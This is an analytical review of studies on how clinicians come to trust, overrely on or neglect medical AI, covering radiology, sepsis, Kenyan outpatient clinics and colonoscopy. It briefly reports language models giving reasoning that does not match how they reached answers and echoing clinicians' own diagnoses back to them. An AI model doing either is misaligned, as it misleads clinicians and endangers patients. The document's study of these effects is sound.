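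Three American physicians reviewed the output of three OpenAI models on 315 cases that included images. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84.1% of cases. They ranked its final answer first in 48.9% of cases, compared with 32.1% for o3 without tools and 19.0% for the older GPT-4o. Their most common reason for trusting the reasoning of o3 with tools was that it cited literature or guidelines.

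Yan and colleagues call these rankings behavioural trust, but the physicians only ranked outputs by how willing they would be to adopt them, which is a stated preference. They didn't diagnose the cases themselves, so the study couldn't show whether they would have abandoned a correct answer or corrected a wrong one. The agentic model was also right more often than the version without tools (34.9% of cases versus about 22%), so the physicians may have preferred it for its better answers and not for its visible steps.

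Physicians ranked the agentic model's answer first in 49 of the 205 cases in which it was wrong (23.9%), which Yan and colleagues count as overreliance. But the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong, so a first place may mean only that an answer was the least bad. Similarly, a correct answer could come second because another model was also correct, yet they count this as aversion to AI. The results are therefore good evidence that these three physicians preferred the agentic model, but very weak evidence about whether they would rely on it appropriately.

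### What text adds to the risk, and what it may do better

Written reasoning, like a heat map, can look like an account of how the system reached its answer without being one. Lack and colleagues point out that the steps a language model displays don't always match the process that produced its answer, and that users often see only a summary. They argue that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons, because text that resembles human thought encourages people to defer to it.

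Text also adds new risks. A doctor can notice when a heat map highlights a ruler instead of a mole, but a language model can write a fluent case for almost any diagnosis. Mentioning an "irregular border" can lead the reader to see one. Citing a real guideline can make a conclusion seem authoritative even when the guideline doesn't support it.

However, a reason can be useful even if the model didn't use it to produce the answer. A doctor who reads that adenosine is dangerous in asthma can check the patient's history and the guideline in a minute or two. A coloured patch on an image contains no claim to check. Written reasons help most when they include a fact the doctor had missed, which may be why retrieved sources help doctors correct their own mistakes.

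Checking an explanation helps much less when it leaves something out. In the asthma case, the version without tools correctly described the heart rhythm and named adenosine as the usual first treatment. But it never mentioned the patient's asthma, which made adenosine the wrong drug, so a doctor could have confirmed every sentence and still given it.

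## How does clinicians' reliance change over months and years of real use?

Most experiments on trust in AI last an hour or two, which is too short to show how clinicians treat a system once it has become part of the job. Hospitals that have used decision support for years have logs of how clinicians responded to it in real decisions, sometimes for tens of thousands of patients. But the hospitals' software, staff and patients also change over those years, so it is hard to tell why clinicians' behaviour changed.

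### Five years of scans for lung clots

A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, kills more than 30% of untreated patients. To find one, a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional CT images for dark gaps in vessels whitened by contrast dye. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 of these scans, which 389 radiologists interpreted at an American academic health system between 2012 and 2024.

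The system's eight sites introduced a deep-learning detector between August 2019 and July 2022. When it finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map. When it finds none, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark.

More than half of the scans date from before the detector arrived or have no recorded AI result, so the findings on agreement come from the other 53,880, read by 169 radiologists. On average, a radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The table shows what happened per 1,000 scans.

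| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI found a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI found no clot | 16 | 878 |

In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, radiologists overruled the AI about equally often in each direction, 17 and 16 times per 1,000 scans. About nine scans in ten show no clot, so a similar number of disagreements makes up a much larger share of the positive results. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones, but two radiologists reading the scans independently would produce the same kind of gap.

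*Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (2026) surveyed 56 clinicians about an AI tool for detecting fractures. Fifty-four said it made them more confident when it found a fracture, but only 32 said it made them more confident in ruling one out. This makes sense because a marked fracture is easy to check, while a negative result gives the doctor nothing to look at. High agreement with negative results is therefore poor evidence that clinicians trust them.

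The lung-clot logs also don't show how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind, because nobody recorded a diagnosis before the alert. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before 99.7% of the alerts arrived, and may often have seen the clot by then.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer alerts

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected 12% or 13%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. The pattern was the same among emergency patients alone. Throughout, radiologists diagnosed a clot in only 2–3% of the scans that the AI had called negative.

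The rejection rate may have fallen because radiologists learned how accurate the detector was or began to check it less carefully. But it could also have fallen without any radiologist treating the detector differently.

One possibility is that the detector improved. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues write that the interface got better, with closer links to the queue and the image viewer, while the core functions stayed the same. They don't report the detector's accuracy year by year or say whether the manufacturer retrained it. Suppose it flags 120 scans, and radiologists accept 84 flags and reject 36, or 30%. An update then removes 24 of the false alarms. Radiologists accept the same 84 flags and reject the other 12, or 12.5% of the new total of 96. The rejection rate has fallen by more than half, though the radiologists have made the same diagnoses.

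The rate at which radiologists diagnosed clots fits a detector with fewer false alarms slightly better than it fits radiologists who had become more willing to accept the AI's flags. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans over the whole period. If it had flagged that share every year, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no change in the monthly rate. This isn't strong evidence, because the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a rise of two points. Yearly counts of the AI's flags and the radiologists' diagnoses would help to settle the matter.

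Staff turnover could also have lowered the rate. The study included 389 radiologists, 309 from before the AI was introduced and 187 from afterwards, so only 107 can have worked in both periods. If half of the first year's radiologists rejected 45% of flags and the other half 15%, the average would be 30%. If those who rejected 45% then left and their replacements rejected 10%, the average would fall to 12.5% even though no individual radiologist's rejection rate had changed.

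The hospitals and patients also changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues count the years from the first rollout in 2019, when three sites started. The other sites joined between July 2020 and July 2022, which could have lowered the average. The first year also included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the number of scans fell noticeably. Emergency patients accounted for 56% of scans before the AI was introduced and 75% afterwards.

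The average number of these scans per radiologist also rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, and the heavier workload might have made radiologists more inclined to accept flags. However, radiologists who read many of these scans accepted flags about as often as those who read few, which counts against this explanation. Fear of missing a clot that the AI had found, and of being sued for it, could also have made radiologists more inclined to accept flags, whatever their workload.

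Several of these explanations could be true at once, and reliance could also have really changed. The most informative comparison would follow radiologists who worked at the first three sites throughout, using only periods when the detector stayed the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effects by comparing sites that adopted it at different times, which would address some of these problems.

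### How much radiologists differ

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked this spread by ranking radiologists by rejection rate each year. The median rate fell from about 20% to 0%. The 95th-percentile rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much to the AI at first and then recovered some independence.

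Chance could account for much of this, because many of the radiologists saw very few flags. The less busy half of the 169 radiologists read 1,920 scans between them. If the AI flagged the usual share, they saw only two or three flags each, on average, over the whole period. Suppose every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting any flag and saw four flags in a year. About 60% of them would reject none, and 7% would reject at least half. The median rejection rate would then be 0%, and a few radiologists would seem strongly sceptical even though all of them were equally likely to reject a flag.

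The busiest quarter of radiologists saw about 100 flags each, enough to estimate each person's rate fairly reliably. The spread of rates within this group would be much better evidence of how far radiologists differ, but the published rankings combine busy and occasional readers.

Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0%. Chance would produce a gap this large about four times in 100 (p = 0.037), and the researchers made several such comparisons, so the finding needs confirmation. The most experienced radiologists accepted 80.6% of flags, compared with 87.2% for those 6 to 10 years out of medical school. This matches experiments in which senior clinicians were more sceptical, but it could easily be due to chance. The difference between day shifts, when radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags, and night shifts (15.4%) could also easily be due to chance.

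The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the preview image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided radiologists into four groups by this measure.

| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Positive results rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19.1% |
| 18% | 12.3% |
| 26% | 9.1% |
| 45% | 19.2% |

The researchers suggest that radiologists who rarely looked at the preview were bypassing the AI, while those who looked most often were examining its evidence and finding faults. If so, radiologists could reach the same rejection rate by ignoring the AI or by checking it carefully. But some radiologists may have looked at the preview more often because, by chance, they received more doubtful flags. Hovering over the preview is also a weak sign of checking, since a radiologist can ignore it and still examine the suspicious vessel closely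 in the full scan.

### What happened to the patients

Later scans could show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Based on the published percentages, the radiologist alone had diagnosed a clot in just 48 of these 1,375 patients, and the AI alone in 26.

In 54% of the 48 cases, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. This doesn't prove that the radiologists had been wrong, because doctors treat a diagnosed clot with blood thinners and it may have gone by the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot the first time, they both found one again in only 36% of cases.

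In eight (31%) of the 26 patients whose flag the radiologist had rejected, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in the second scan. The radiologist may have wrongly dismissed some of these clots the first time, while others may have formed later. The patients who came back were probably those whose symptoms had persisted, so the figure doesn't apply to rejected flags in general.

Death rates are no more conclusive. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe them as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days of a patient's first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would explain. The pandemic and the growing share of emergency patients could account for the rise, so it isn't evidence that the AI did harm. Still, the figures offer little reassurance about the effects of greater agreement.

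### A consult button in Kenyan clinics

Radiologists in the lung-clot study received the AI's result automatically, but clinicians at Penda Health, a company that runs outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, had to request AI feedback. Most of these clinicians were clinical officers, who have a degree in clinical care but are not medical doctors. They clicked a button in the patient record to send the visit notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests or treatment.

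In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed all 258,106 visits to Penda's 16 clinics between February and September 2024. The share of visits in which clinicians used the button rose from 4% to 47%. They used it 1,871 times in February, 5,156 in May and 20,085 in September. The only change to the tool in these months was a new option for feedback on documentation, which clinicians hardly used. Software improvements are therefore less likely to explain the increase here than in the lung-clot study.

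The researchers also held interviews and group discussions with 42 staff members. Seven recalled that they were at first sceptical of the tool or afraid it would replace them. Staff said their confidence grew with training sessions, support from colleagues and improvements in usability. Obong'o and colleagues think this probably explains the rise in use. Their explanation is reasonable, but the study had no comparison clinics without the training, and staff may have misremembered their early fears after months of use.

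The logs recorded the visit and the clinic but not the clinician, so they can't show whether nearly all staff came to use the tool in about half of their visits or half of the staff used it in every visit and the rest never did. Eighteen staff said they relied on it for several kinds of task; ten said they used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision; and six said they kept it for complex or unclear cases.

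Higher use doesn't show that clinicians relied on the tool appropriately, because the logs didn't record what they did with the advice. Clinicians also tended to skip the tool when they felt sure, so they got no second opinion when they were confident but wrong.

The ratings aren't a good measure of calibration either. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive, with only about 120 negative ratings out of 23,400. If 5% of the rated responses contained a mistake, clinicians must have approved more than 1,000 flawed ones. In interviews, staff reported errors such as recommendations of drugs that aren't available in Kenya and a cough syrup that the model mistook for an antibiotic. A thumbs-up may have meant only that the response was useful overall or quick to read.

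Clinicians may also have liked some of the advice because it repeated their own ideas. The model received their notes and any diagnosis they had already entered. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with written cases, examined this effect in 58 cases in which clinicians had listed three possible diagnoses. The AI's answer included all three in 48% of cases when it had seen the clinician's list first, but in only 3% when it answered independently.

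### One hospital before, during and after rollout

Staff at a large public hospital in Brisbane became more sceptical of a commercial system that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans as they used it. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) held 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers. They did 16 in the year before the system arrived, 9 during the eight-week rollout and 18 in the year after.

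Before the system's rollout, staff hoped for faster reports and a lighter workload. One trainee thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". During the rollout, staff complained of false alarms, long delays and too many extra images, and their trust fell. Few had received any training, and some didn't know the system was live.

A year later, staff had settled into different habits. Some wrote their report first and then glanced at the AI's findings as a safety check, which kept their own reading independent. One consultant held back finished reports for hours in case the AI's results arrived late. Others ignored the AI. A senior consultant compared it to a trainee "with clever ideas, but they're all wrong".

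Naicker and colleagues conclude that early mistrust persisted even after the system improved. Laboratory studies give mixed evidence on whether first impressions last in this way. But in the study's interviews, staff were still reporting problems with accuracy, reliability and speed a year after the rollout, so their distrust may simply have been a response to the problems they were still having.

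The researchers also counted every obstacle that staff mentioned. Mentions per interview rose from 3.5 before the rollout to 6.1 during it, then fell to 4.6 afterwards. The totals were 56, 55 and 82, but they can't be compared directly because the number of interviews differed. Mentions of things that helped rose from 1.1 per interview to 1.6 and then 1.8. The counts don't measure how serious each problem was. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (2026), a four-year evaluation that sorted its findings with the same framework, found the framework poor at capturing change over time.

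Only nine people in Brisbane gave more than one interview, largely because hospital staff rotate often. The fall in trust therefore comes mostly from comparing different groups of colleagues, and the trainee who felt obliged to use the system may not be among those who later ignored it. Even so, the complaints during the rollout were specific and consistent enough that trust probably did fall.

### A sepsis alert that clinicians answered

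Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, becomes more dangerous with every hour without treatment. Many hospitals use automatic alerts for it, often with poor results. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), many American trainee doctors described their existing alerts as disruptive and unhelpful.

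The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, had a much better reception. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an assessment of the patient after 89% of them, compared with a response rate of 6–45% for most alert systems. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they assessed.

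Clinicians answered almost every alert and disagreed with most of them. The radiologists in the lung-clot study accepted 84% of positive results, but they didn't necessarily trust their system more. Sepsis is harder to recognise than a clot on a scan, and an early-warning system is meant to raise some false alarms so that it misses fewer patients. The 89% response rate is best understood as a measure of attention, while the 38% agreement rate depends on both how often the alerts were correct and what clinicians thought of them.

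In 2018 and 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, where TREWS had been running for at least six months, to find out why clinicians paid attention to it. None of them fully understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly believed it checked vital signs against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. They didn't think knowing the reasoning behind a particular alert would change their decisions. They came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing that colleagues or department heads recommended it, and learning how its developers had tested it.

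The design probably helped too. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert, so that doctors would have something to confirm at the bedside. Clinicians could also ask the developers questions and request changes. Some still worried that colleagues would defer to the tool and stop assessing patients themselves. Some clinicians said clinical trials would persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared. Others said they would need to dismiss an alert and later learn that the patient had sepsis.

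The clinicians were interviewed only once, so their account of how their trust grew relies on memory. Some of the research team also had a financial interest in TREWS, and the hospital may have been unusually receptive.

A related 2022 study by Adams and colleagues found lower mortality among sepsis patients whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, so the difference may reflect care that patients would have received anyway. A doctor who answers quickly may work on a better-staffed ward, and a patient with obvious sepsis is likely to get both a quick confirmation and quick antibiotics.

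Patient outcomes reveal little about clinicians' reliance on alerts if nobody records how they respond to them. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) studied the rollout of an alert in Korean hospitals but didn't measure whether staff acknowledged or acted on it. If patients do better after such a rollout, staff may have followed the alerts, or something else in the hospital may have improved.

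### What logs, interviews and repeated surveys can each show

Surveys of the same clinicians before and after their hospital adopts a system would measure changes in trust most directly, but they are rare. The closest examples come from experiments and short pilots. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they had tried it on written cases. Because the share started at 91%, there was little room for a larger increase.

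Asking clinicians about their trust more often can show when it changes. Rainey and colleagues found that radiographers' trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 out of 5 over their study. The radiographers also rated their trust after each examination, and these ratings averaged 3.0, so trust had already fallen while they were working through the cases.

Participants tend to drop out of repeated surveys in real clinics. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, asked 29 physicians and medical students in Portugal to rate an AI assistant on each of five working days. The average rating for help with decisions was 4.07 out of 5 on the first day and 4.25 on the last, but the number of respondents fell from 27 to 12. Only ten people answered every day, and their ratings showed no detectable change. People who find a tool useless may be the first to stop rating it, in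 which case the average can stay high while opinion gets worse. Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant, and nobody checked whether its answers were correct.

The table compares the main field studies on the two points that matter most for measuring change in reliance.

| Study | Type of evidence | Did it follow the same people? | Did it check whether the advice was correct? |
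|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Five years of logs | Not in the published yearly rates | Only indirectly, for patients with a second scan |
| Obong'o and colleagues | Eight months of logs, plus interviews | No | No |
| Naicker and colleagues | Interviews before, during and after rollout | Nine people | No |
| Henry and colleagues | One round of interviews, with figures from logs | No | In the logs, but not for the people interviewed |
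| Corga da Silva and colleagues | Daily ratings for five days | Ten people | No |

Logs cover nearly every decision and don't depend on anyone's memory or wish to please, but they don't record the reasons for them. In a log, the Brisbane consultant who wrote the report before looking at the AI would be hard to distinguish from a colleague who never looked at it. Interviews can distinguish the two, but the people who agree to talk may not be typical and may not know how much the AI affects them. Surveys can track changes in attitude but not in decisions.

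Research on clinicians still relies heavily on self-reports. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 28 reported an increase in clinicians' stated trust, confidence or willingness to use a system. Only 11 reported what the review counts as a favourable change in behaviour, such as following advice more often or overriding it less.

The methods are more useful in combination. Suppose a log shows that a radiologist rejected 30% of a detector's flags in her first year and 12% in her third. In an interview, she says the detector used to mistake blurred images for clots and no longer does. Researchers can check the update history to see whether the manufacturer fixed this fault, and the log to see whether the flags she used to reject were mostly on blurred images. If she also accepts more flags on sharp images than before, the update doesn't explain the whole change,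 and researchers would have to find out how many of those flags were correct.

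## Does long use make clinicians better judges of the advice or weaker checkers?

Clinicians who reject less of a system's advice after a year or two may have learned when it is right, or they may have stopped looking closely. The fall in rejected lung-clot findings from 30% to 12% fits both explanations, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians who are learning should reject less of the correct advice but at least as much of the wrong advice, while those who are checking less carefully should reject less of both.

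### Why agreement can't settle it

In an invented example, a detector raises 1,000 alerts a year, 800 correct and 200 wrong. The table shows how a group of radiologists responds in the first year and two ways they might respond in the third.

| | Correct alerts rejected | Wrong alerts rejected | All alerts rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 160 (20%) | 140 (70%) | 30% | 780 |
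| Third year, after learning | 40 (5%) | 140 (70%) | 18% | 900 |
| Third year, with weaker checking | 96 (12%) | 84 (42%) | 18% | 788 |

Agreement with the detector rises from 70% to 82% whether radiologists become better judges of its alerts or weaker checkers. Accuracy also rises in both cases, but by only eight decisions when checking weakens. That small gain occurs because correct alerts outnumber wrong ones four to one, so accepting more of both still improves accuracy slightly. However, the number of wrong alerts that radiologists accept rises from 60 to 116, and a hospital that tracked only agreement and accuracy would not notice the increase.

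A fall in both kinds of rejection doesn't prove carelessness, however. Someone who discovers that a detector is right four times in five has good reason to accept alerts they would once have doubted, and some of those will be wrong. Suppose the radiologists study each scan as carefully as in the first year but accept alerts on weaker evidence. In a standard statistical model, where correct alerts tend to look more convincing than wrong ones but with some overlap, they would reach the same 18% rejection rate by rejecting about 76 correct alerts and 104 wrong ones. The share of wrong alerts they reject can therefore fall from 70% to 52% with no loss of care. A fall to 42% means that they have become worse at distinguishing correct alerts from wrong ones.

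To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know whether each alert was right, including those that radiologists accepted, and they can't judge that from the radiologist's own report. A panel could reread a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's result or the original report. The sample would have to cover the same radiologists and the same version of the software, and include many errors. With only 50 wrong alerts, a rejection rate of 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too wide to exclude 42%. The panel would also have to reread scans without alerts, because a radiologist who relies on the detector may overlook clots it missed.

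The field studies of lung clots, sepsis alerts and Kenyan clinics have no data on calibration, and Strong and colleagues found that relatively few of the 140 studies they reviewed measured it. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from experiments with planted errors and studies of how doctors perform when the AI is switched off.

### How checking could weaken

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it seems reliable. Automation bias acts later, when people make a decision. A complacent radiologist is more prone to it because they have gathered less evidence of their own to weigh against the system's output.

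A long run of correct advice can make even a conscientious person complacent. Suppose a detector is right in 49 of 50 alerts and a proper check takes a minute. A radiologist who checks every alert spends 50 minutes to find one error. After two weeks with no errors, the checks can seem a waste of time. If the radiologist then stops checking, nearly every day goes as before. The occasional accepted error may not come to light, because clinicians often learn outcomes late or never, so experience would seem to confirm that the checks were unnecessary.

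When clinicians are busy, each minute spent checking one scan delays the next. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Clinicians under this strain seem likely to drop the checks that rarely find anything. But there is little direct evidence of this, and radiologists who read many of the lung-clot scans accepted flags about as often as those who read few.

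Experiments show that AI can change how clinicians search an image. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the AI steered their attention in those cases rather than making them careless throughout. In another mammography experiment, cited in the colonoscopy study below, detection got worse when readers expected AI support.

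These effects appeared within an experiment, so they don't show that checking gets weaker over months of use. They do show that missing marks can mislead radiologists, as false marks can. Counting only how radiologists respond to alerts would overlook the effect of missing marks.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. Each suggestion gave a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table, based on figures that Sánchez reports, shows how often the radiologists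 chose the correct category.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was correct. This would be hard to notice in a hospital. If the AI were right 95% of the time, these figures would imply an overall accuracy of 76.7% for the inexperienced group and 80.5% for the very experienced group. A manager might conclude that the AI had nearly closed the gap between them, even though the newer radiologists would be misreading four in five of the cases the AI got wrong.

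The 11 inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They may have known too little to contest the suggestions, in which case it was reasonable to defer to a system that had been right ten times in a row. Lack of knowledge is a weaker excuse for the very experienced radiologists, who still got more than half of these cases wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that the run of correct advice caused the deference. Every radiologist began with the same ten correct suggestions, so there was no comparison group that saw an early error. We also can't use the figures to predict what happens in a clinic. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a product in use, which could have made the radiologists more wary. But no patient depended on the result, so they may have taken less care than usual.

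A smaller study supports the finding about experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The readers judged the same scans in both conditions, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the change.

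In both studies, "experience" means practice at reading images, not at using AI. The senior readers probably got most of that practice before such software was common. If that practice protects them, it matters whether doctors who use AI every day keep it.

### What happened when the AI was off

Researchers can study this question in colonoscopy because doctors can do the same examination with the software on or off. They pass a camera through the bowel and remove any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

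Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

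This was the first field evidence that using AI might make doctors worse without it, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier, more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The patients may have differed too. The researchers couldn't fully adjust for why patients had come for a colonoscopy, because they didn't know the reason for 37% of them.

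On the days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734), compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Doctors with the same skill and the same kind of patients should have done better with AI than before it, since AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points in an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The lower rate is what one would expect if heavier workloads or different patients had reduced detection on all days and the AI had made up part of the loss. Lost skill could produce the same figures only if it also made doctors worse when they had the AI's help, or if this AI did little for them.

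Much of the fall also came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop back on their own, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody recorded how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

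One common criticism is less convincing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a real loss of skill as hard to reconcile with the unchanged number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer. But these were rare, at about 0.06 per examination before and after, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half. Advanced adenomas are also often large, so a doctor who had become slightly less attentive would probably miss small growths first.

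Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that the doctors may instead have changed their habits. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation, meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else. An experiment that Zhou describes is consistent with this, since doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI marked the polyps. A habit of waiting for the marks would do harm when none appeared, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

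### Later evidence on lost skill

A prospective trial in Norway has since tested whether any loss persists. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, because counting these polyps doesn't require laboratory results. The table compares the two studies.

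| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss or gain in skill after the AI was removed. The inexperienced group's apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Of the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

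The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after AI is removed. The experienced Norwegians may also have shown no clear decline because they never relied on the AI, which didn't measurably help them.

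Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. But doctors naturally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it, and a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI distracts them with trivial growths. If distraction alone explained the gap, doctors using AI would have missed more than half of the cancers. A difference between the patients seems more likely, even though the letter describes the groups as well matched.

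Trainees also risk never acquiring the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has. The little evidence from colonoscopy suggests the opposite effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and report that those who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain this.

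### Clinicians who give the advice too little weight

Some evidence suggests that clinicians rely on AI too little, contrary to the worry that they accept its advice without enough checking. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2025), summarised by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The researchers call this automation neglect.

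Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia. The AI then reports a finding that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. If this is new information, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 4:4, a probability of 50%. A radiologist who moves only to 30% has responded in the right direction but ignored much of the information.

If clinicians start out giving the advice too little weight, some of the later rise in agreement is a correction. A radiologist who at first dismisses a good detector's findings can accept many more of them before overreliance becomes the larger problem. But the experiment measured what radiologists believed in a controlled setting, so it can't show whether they would neglect the advice less after using it in daily work.

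According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues (2026) found that with systems that offer a second opinion, disuse was both more common and more consequential than overreliance, and appropriate reliance was well below chance. The same group of doctors can show both disuse and the overreliance seen in the mammography experiment, where radiologists followed a lot of wrong advice.

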